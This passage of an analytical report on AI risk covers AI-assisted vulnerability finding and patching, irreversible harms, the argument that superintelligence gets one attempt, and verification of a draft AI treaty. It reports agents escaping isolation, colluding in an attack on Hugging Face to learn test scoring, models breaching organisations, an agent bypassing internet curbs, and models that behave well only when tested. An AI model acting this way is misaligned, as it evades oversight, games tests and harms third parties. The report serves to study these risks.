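| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, maintainers were patching a larger share of the flaws, but the number waiting for a patch had roughly tripled. Anthropic's models had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody outside the company had checked. Anthropic says human checking is what limits the pace.

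The dashboard is an imperfect measure. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some real flaws are not worth fixing, and maintainers have had little time to patch recently reported ones. Three of the totals fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many findings were duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Outside critics think the achievement is smaller than it looks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, though the dashboard showed 421. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of findings high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing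 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity had counted 217 fixes by November.

*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But it prevents outsiders from verifying most of what the partners found or fixed, which is probably where the programme did the most good.

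Companies are also slow to install patches. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, which is fairly optimistic overall, cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to deal with a critical flaw.

By 13 November 2026, researchers and companies had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches, which a school or small hospital could not do. They also describe a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems.

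Finding software flaws no longer takes much skill. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours, and he had no coding experience. He reported the flaw, but a criminal could have found it the same way.

So far the damage seems to have grown more slowly than the number of flaws. The Times Leader editorial cites a Google report that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, puts the historical rate at 5% or 6% and sees no sign that it is rising. The two rates are so far apart that they probably measure different things. Even if the rate stays constant, the number of exploited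 flaws will double when the total does.

*Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), a newsletter, reports another Google figure second-hand. Attackers exploited an average of 8 "zero-days" (flaws that had no fix yet) a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. An increase of about a third is small compared with a doubling of disclosures, but the August figure may be an early sign of something worse.

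The result of the test is therefore mixed. Large companies adapted quickly, at least in the software they control, and no general collapse followed. Volunteers and small organisations fell further behind, even though they had months of warning, the repairs required few resources and defenders had the best model. Few other defences will have all of these advantages.

### Can AI speed up the defence?

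AI can shorten the time needed to build a defence. Microsoft tested a tool on Linux that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw, according to the Times Leader editorial. Companies that used Anthropic's commercial security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer.

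AI speeds up some steps of a defence much more than others. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw, 14 to write a patch and 45 to test and install it, or 89 days in all. If AI cuts the first two steps to one day each, the total is still 47 days. Testing and installation are slow because a bad patch can stop a hospital or a bank from working, and because somebody has to find every machine that runs the software.

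AI also speeds up attackers, who have fewer such delays. Daniel says that a working demonstration of an attack used to appear a month or two after a flaw became public, and reached criminals' toolkits a month or two after that. He says this now takes hours or days. If attackers go from needing three months to needing two days, while defenders go from 89 days to 47, the defence will arrive about 45 days after the attack, when before it would have been ready at about the same time.

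The long-term outlook is better. Daniel expects developers to use AI to remove flaws before they release software, so new programs should start out safer than old ones. This could give defenders a lasting advantage, since nobody has to patch a flaw that was removed before release. The danger is greatest while old software is still in use, which could be many years for hospitals.

### What would settle the question

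If the number of reported flaws waiting for a patch falls while AI keeps finding new ones, defenders are catching up. Figures on how quickly hospitals, schools and water companies install patches would be more useful, but nobody seems to publish them regularly. The number and cost of successful attacks matter more than the share of flaws that attackers exploit, because a small share of a fast-growing total can still do a lot of harm.

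Another useful date will be when an open-weight model first completes both of AISI's simulated attacks. The time from April 2026 to that date will be a fair estimate of the buffer that followed Mythos. A buffer of a year or more would make adaptation look much more feasible than one of six months. AISI also plans to add active defenders to its simulations. If models that can get through an undefended network usually fail against a defended one, ordinary security measures are more effective than the present figures suggest.

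It would also help to compare the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing with similar ones outside it. If those with early access patched faster and suffered fewer break-ins, extra time is valuable and a slowdown could provide more of it. If they did no better, a slowdown would be unlikely to help unless governments also paid for people to install the patches.

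## Whether some AI harms allow no second attempt

Most cyberattacks leave the victim able to repair the flaw and prepare better for the next one. Adaptation depends heavily on this ability to recover and learn. Boilers and cars became safer because people survived the accidents, worked out what had gone wrong and made changes. That process cannot start if the first full occurrence of a harm leaves nobody able to respond.

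### What the argument claims

The argument that adaptation cannot protect against such harms has four steps:

1. Societies adapt mainly by suffering a failure, learning from it and preventing the next one.
2. They can do this only if the failure leaves people with enough knowledge, freedom and resources to change things.
3. Some AI harms, if they happened in full, would take these away.
4. Therefore societies cannot adapt to those harms by waiting for them to happen.

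This conclusion is fairly narrow, because people can still prepare in advance and learn from smaller failures. To show that adaptation offers no protection at all, one also has to show that people would learn too little from foresight and smaller failures. Most of the disagreement is about this second claim.

Three properties of a harm are easy to confuse. A harm is large if it kills or ruins a great many people, irreversible if nobody can undo it, and unannounced if no smaller failures show people what is coming. Each can occur without the others. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, but societies recovered. Nobody can recall a leaked AI model, but the leak may do little damage. The rise in sea levels may be both large and irreversible, but scientists have warned of it for decades.

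A harm allows no second attempt when it is large and irreversibly destroys people's ability to respond. If it also comes without warning, they cannot practice before their only attempt.

| Harm | Possible size | Could people respond afterwards? | Would smaller failures come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Millions of deaths or more | Probably, except in the most extreme cases | Natural outbreaks give some practice, but an attack could come without warning |
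| Sudden loss of control | Everyone | No, if the AI can defeat attempts to correct it | Disputed |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Everyone | At first, but perhaps not later | Yes, though people may not see them as failures |

An engineered pandemic could be one of the worst events in history and still leave most people alive and able to respond. Companies had COVID vaccines about a year after the first known cases. The exception would be a pandemic so deadly that hospitals, food supplies and governments broke down together. Adaptation can therefore help against most engineered pandemics, but governments should build defences beforehand because the first one might be terrible.

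### When adaptation leads to the harm

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that societies could adapt to a gradual loss of human influence, even though it would leave people time to respond. They argue that institutions work for people partly because of votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because they depend on human work, a dependence that AI could end. Even a dictator, for example, needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them because nobody has ever lived without it.

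The nearest existing example is a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every state might come to resemble one.

The loss could also look like success. People might stay rich, crime might fall and public services might improve while AI systems made more of the decisions and fewer people could understand those decisions. People might find only later that they could not compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy.

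Sensible adaptations could make this worse. Suppose AI replaces many workers, and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. Citizens would then rely on the state for income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People would solve an economic problem by relying more on a government that is itself under pressure to hand decisions to AI. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content also gains more power over what they read and watch.

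Building technical defences can also lead people to give up control to AI. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can deal with software flaws. Letting AI do the checking is an obvious way to speed up. Bernardi and colleagues expect that AI systems' work may become too hard for people to supervise without AI auditors. A society that hurried to adapt could therefore give up control faster than one that adapted slowly.

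*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless says that managing this risk depends in large part on how society integrates AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Both matter, but the example of state support suggests that a government could meet everyone's basic needs and still leave people powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's influence, such as mandatory human oversight and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that adopted such rules alone might also fall behind countries where people had given up more control to AI. This collective action problem is a reason for binding coordination on how states use AI as well as how they develop it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody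 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or status also organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the trend. He adds that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

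Resistance makes it less likely that people will quietly lose power to AI, though a violent conflict over AI would also be bad. Timing matters too, because a strike against automation achieves little once employers no longer need the workers. The loss of power is probably reversible at first but may become irreversible later, and nobody knows when that would happen.

### Adapting to a system that resists correction

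Sudden loss of control is a harder test for adaptation, because the AI system would oppose the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues offer measures against losing control to AI decision-makers, but only as illustrations, and they don't claim that each would work. It is still useful to ask which of them would help if a capable system resisted correction.

| Measure | Kind of adaptation | Use against a system that resists |
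|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of certain high-stakes roles until trials have shown that it is trustworthy | Avoidance | Helpful beforehand, because it limits what the system controls, but the system may behave well only during the trials |
| Require human approval for some actions, such as launching nuclear weapons | Defence | Helpful if the action is physically impossible without a person, but weak if the system can deceive that person |
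| Audit important AI decisions before acting on them | Defence | Limited if people cannot follow the reasoning, or if the auditors are similar AI systems |
| Protect whistleblowers | Defence | Helpful for exposing what a company has hidden, less so for what the system has hidden from the company |
| Invest in making AI do what people want | Defence | The most useful if it succeeds, but it has to succeed beforehand |
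| Remove harmful AI decision-makers | Remedy | Fails if the system can prevent its removal |
| Share reports of incidents | Remedy | Helpful for learning from weaker systems, too late for the one that has escaped control |

Measures put in place before anything goes wrong hold up best. Remedies hold up worst, because they work only if somebody can still change the system. Making AI do what people want is the most promising measure, but it changes the AI itself, so it is arguably an intervention in AI development rather than adaptation.

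Adaptation therefore has a useful but limited role. A power station with manual controls, or a bank that can run without its AI agents, gives a hostile AI system less to seize. Such precautions might defeat a moderately capable system, but it is much less certain that they would defeat a superintelligence.

### The case that superintelligence must be right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some AI harms would allow no second attempt. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and a later one when a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Developers can safely experiment only in the earlier period,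 but their methods have to work in the later one. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, concludes that developers can never thoroughly test those methods in the conditions of the later period.

The supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose a country is thinking of giving a man absolute power and first makes him the mock dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and could still overpower him. His good behavior would reveal little about what he would do with an army. An AI system that cannot yet win a conflict with humans has a similar reason to cooperate, whatever its goals.

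Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy if untrustworthy systems often pass too. Suppose a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and a trustworthy one always passes. If an untrustworthy one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is trustworthy from 50% to 91%. If an untrustworthy one can behave well when tested and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. The dispute is largely about which pass rate is more realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes the 95% figure more plausible.

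*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) supports the case with engineering failures. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 it sent an update to help the ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not send a correction.

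Another example is the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. NASA had experience with earlier probes, tests on the ground and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky accepts that the earlier lessons helped a great deal, but argues that they were not enough because the probe met conditions that nobody had fully reproduced on Earth. The engineers were still alive to build another probe, but if developers fail with superintelligence, he wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023, they cannot learn from the mistake "because you are dead". *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* quotes this passage.

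These examples show that careful people can fail when they get only one attempt, but not how likely they are to fail. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany got around in 1940. One reader replied in the discussion of *Irretrievability* that the Germans also had only one attempt, and their plan worked. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, whether a hostile AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

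### The case that there will be warnings and practice

Many critics accept that there could be a first critical attempt but expect people to be much better prepared for it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, expects researchers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says developers can improve their safeguards with each new model.

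In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher compares AI systems to a series of people, each more capable than the last, who rise from intern to manager to mayor before anyone makes one a dictator. For there to be no warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow over time. If people lose control anyway, the researcher thinks it will be because they wasted many chances to learn.

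To extend the earlier arithmetic, suppose an untrustworthy system passes each test 80% of the time. It would pass all five separate tests only about 33% of the time, so five passes raise the probability that a system is trustworthy from 50% to 75%. This calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching an untrustworthy system. If a deception that gets past the first test would also get past the other four, those four add no evidence.

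Repairs can also make test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous tendencies and its developers can detect 90 of them. After they fix those 90, the model passes every test but still has the ten they cannot detect. A falling number of failures could mean that the model is safer, that its faults are better hidden, or both.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI would ever reach the position that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. They accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely but think people can still withhold dangerous power. "Control comes in many flavors," they write, and most lie between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve every action. People can give a system only the resources its task requires, make it stop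 automatically when it crosses a limit, or let it take only reversible actions. They can also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings.

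This is a good account of how careful organisations handle unreliable tools, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in order to gain more access. The optimism also depends on a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If that is wrong, the controls might be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that when a person must approve every AI decision, usually either the person approves decisions without properly checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same competition, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to do badly in the market because it will make too many errors.

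The time available for practice also matters. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, estimates that three years of work with near-human systems would cut the likelihood of an AI takeover by about two-thirds. This is only a personal estimate, but if warnings do help, even people who are optimistic about society's ability to learn have a reason to want the extra time an agreement could provide.

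### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about how well developers learn. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another before and during the July attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This goal is far from seeking power, but pursuing even a pointless goal can cause real harm.

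On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Learning from failure worked in several respects. Nobody lost control permanently. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face attack, and both companies paused some of their work and tightened their controls. As critics of the first-attempt argument predicted, the failures were large enough to worry people but small enough to survive.

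The record on detection is worse. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The tests behind Anthropic's disclosure went back to April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove reliable before anyone trusts it with important work, but in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm.

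Similar incidents recurred. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI had announced a pause a month before because of the earlier attack.

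The recurrence shows that a serious warning, a public investigation and a pause were not enough to prevent another escape. It doesn't show that learning has failed, because two months is a short time to fix a difficult problem and companies that look harder will also find more incidents. None of these incidents tested whether developers could catch a system that was trying to stay hidden, since an undiscovered incident cannot appear in the record.

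### What would show that warnings scale

If lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, researchers should be able to use earlier models to predict how a new one will behave. Before testing the new model, they could write down how often they expect it to deceive people or exceed its authority. Accurate predictions over several generations, especially across a sudden jump in capability, would be good evidence that the lessons carry over, while repeated errors would be evidence that they don't.

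Researchers could also plant faults in models. One team would train a model to pursue a secret goal, and a second team, not told the goal, would try to find it. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, a test that found no fault would be stronger evidence that there was none. If it succeeded less often, developers would have reason to distrust such results, even if they had many of them.

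As a further check, developers could publish how many real incidents their own monitoring caught, how long each incident took to discover, and whether a similar one occurred after the fix. It would be encouraging if discovery times fell from weeks to minutes while models became more capable.

One participant in the discussion of *A non-review* wants developers first to show that they can nearly eliminate bad behaviour, such as lying or deleting a user's code, in their existing models. The participant would also be impressed by a complete explanation of the workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Another participant replied that pursuing ever lower failure rates can make researchers feel they are progressing while the underlying problem remains. Planting faults for other researchers to find would help settle the disagreement, because those who planted them would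 know what the others had missed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking gradual loss of human influence by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A government agency could test that by periodically running without its AI systems or overruling them on something important. If it could no longer do so without serious disruption, the loss would already be hard to reverse.

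None of these tests could include a system that was really able to take over, because a failed test would be the disaster. Developers would always have to extrapolate from the strongest system they had safely tested, which is more reliable when the next system is only slightly stronger.

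## Whether an AI agreement could be verified, enforced and ended

If developers cannot safely test the most dangerous systems, states could agree not to build them until researchers understand more. Scher and colleagues published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. They call its numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise, but they are exact enough to show where the agreement would be strong and where it might fail.

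### What the draft would limit

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft measures computing hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip built for AI.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
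| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |
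| Making AI chips | Only where inspectors can track the chips from the factory onwards |

These limits are strict enough that training another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would require a special exemption. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The treaty limits further training separately because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Nobody can recall the open-weight ones, but this limit would make it harder to improve them much.

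Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few private individuals. By the draft's estimate, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just below the limit could escape monitoring but would need two years to complete a banned training run.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, place it in a declared facility and list its chips in a register, which they would update every 90 days. But according to the forecast in an appendix to the draft, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 1,000 by the tenth, but those of about 16 only in the second year, after the 120-day deadline.

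The draft's research restrictions would cover more efficient training, ways of spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. That is few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without attracting attention. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, and they come closest to the control over researchers that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

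### How inspectors would check compliance

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. The other parties would first have to know where the AI chips are, and then what they are being used for. If the agreement also relied on tests of finished models, the other parties would have to make sure the tests were genuine.

Inspectors could use existing methods to start locating chips. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips, check their identification numbers and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips this way is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, which can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

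Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, so a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure version to take two to four years to develop.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic. The main ways to check differ in how soon they could be ready and how much they would reveal.

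| Method | How it works | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Inspectors confirm that the chips have no power | Under a year | Stops useful work as well |
| Slow connections | Small groups of chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with other groups | Under a year | New training methods may need less communication |
| Power and network readings | Inspectors record the pattern of approved work, then look for departures from it | Under two years | Inspectors need to see the code at first, and after any big change |
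| Repeating samples of the work | A facility that both sides trust re-runs parts of what the operator says it did | One to five years | Both sides must believe that the facility will not leak secrets |
| A secure processor beside each chip | It monitors or restricts the chip, and tampering destroys the chip | Two to five years | Each side must be sure that the other has not built in a back door |

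Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished chatbot needs to send out only text. A slow link between groups of, say, 128 chips would therefore block a large training run but leave the chatbot working. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

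However, this method does not fit the draft's very low limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an isolated group of 128 H100s could reach that limit in about three months, while a limit of 10²⁶ would take about 25 years to reach. Under the draft, inspectors would have to use much smaller groups or add another method.

An operator could also try to account for all of its chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. A banned training run would take only about 281,000 of them, or 4%, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the time to rule one out. That is difficult even for an honest operator, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which chips do 50% more work than the operator declares, and a dishonest operator could hide banned work in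 that difference.

A government could cheat on tests of finished models by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware can compare the two models, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. Even when the right model is tested, testers find only what they know how to look for.

Physical access can make up for missing verification technology. If governments needed an agreement next year, inspectors could live at the data centres and read the code. But a government might guard that code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control. To reduce it, the draft allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of those sites.

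### Are chips a real bottleneck?

All these checks depend on chips being hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that chips can be AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, but the supply of advanced chips in 2025 suggests they underestimate how much governments could control. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sold the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three companies dominated the supply of specialized memory. A government could not easily copy this supply chain in secret.

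There were already gaps, though. China was developing its own supply chain, and smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Even 100,000 is more than 6,000 times the number in the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

The bottleneck also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, an unmonitored cluster will soon be able to do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

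| Years of progress | Operations needed for a capability that takes 10²⁴ today | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

In response, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. But to give the same protection after three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single H100. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

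How long the chip limits remain effective therefore depends mostly on the research restrictions. Even imperfect restrictions could help. If they slowed the improvement from threefold to 30% a year, the computing needed would take about 18 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four. But a single breakthrough could erase much of that extra time, possibly without warning.

Existing models could also help people get around the restrictions. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously able to speed up AI research substantially, but Alexandr Wang has since warned that forthcoming models could automate it. If they can, inspectors will have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how developers train new ones, and nobody knows how well that would work.

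Chips are a bottleneck for training the most advanced models, but probably a temporary one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hardware controls cannot contain a given capability forever, but states might still be able to use them to slow progress at the frontier for several years.

### What would happen after a breach

Under the draft, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was not good enough, inspectors could demand to see a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The treaty's Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions.

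As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions", such as sabotaging an AI project by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The government taking the action would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

This procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the countries for which it matters most. They would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would have to be unanimous to order an inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it denied the great powers a veto, and the draft, perhaps realistically, gives them one. Each country could still gather intelligence on the other and act alone, as it could without a treaty.

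The military threat is also not very convincing between China and the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so each government might doubt that the other would take that risk. The most credible penalty would be ending the agreement, but this would deter cheating only if detection were very likely.

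Detection would also have to be fast. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, and 100,000 could pass it in about three hours. A violator would have finished the training run long before its five days to reply were over. The low limit helps because a model just above it would probably be far from superintelligence, so the other side would have time to react, though nobody knows how much.

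Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make the penalty more automatic. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either arrangement would avoid air strikes but give each government power over computers that the other's economy might depend on. Both governments would have to trust the switches, so neither arrangement could start soon.

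### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to accept limits if they can see how the limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Lennart Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None defined an achievement, such as reducing a danger to a safe level, that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how long the treaty would last and how a country could leave if the goal had not been met. The United States used such a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles.

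Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a country can still change its mind and leave.
- Verifiability: whether all parties can tell that the condition has been met.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

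He ranks them in that order of importance, assuming the governments take AI about as seriously as nuclear war was taken in the 1960s. He rates no condition highly on every criterion.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unless all parties agree | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
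| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be decided later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If governments could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

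The disadvantage is that a government that wanted to resume racing could refuse to agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date, and its limits would continue unless the United States and China both agreed to relax them. Its suggested conditions for lifting the limits include years of success in solving alignment problems and a globally monitored AI project. Requiring both to agree is safer if the danger is real, but governments would find the agreement much harder to sign, because a rival could keep the limits in place forever.

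The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would want to be free of the limits before it finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, as about 72% of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements were longer. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

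Scher and colleagues want a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would protect the other members, but a government leaving because it feared a rival would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. A notice period of four months is more realistic for the departing country, though it gives the others little time to respond.

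### Why preparedness is hard to verify

Finke rates progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and societal resilience, as the most accurate condition. It is also the one that people who want to combine limits with adaptation would most naturally choose. But he rates its verifiability as only medium, and even that may be too high.

Verification is difficult partly because an AI system's safeguards can hold up in one test and fail in the next. In one case he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Countries that relied on the first result to decide when to relax a treaty's limits would have relaxed them too early.

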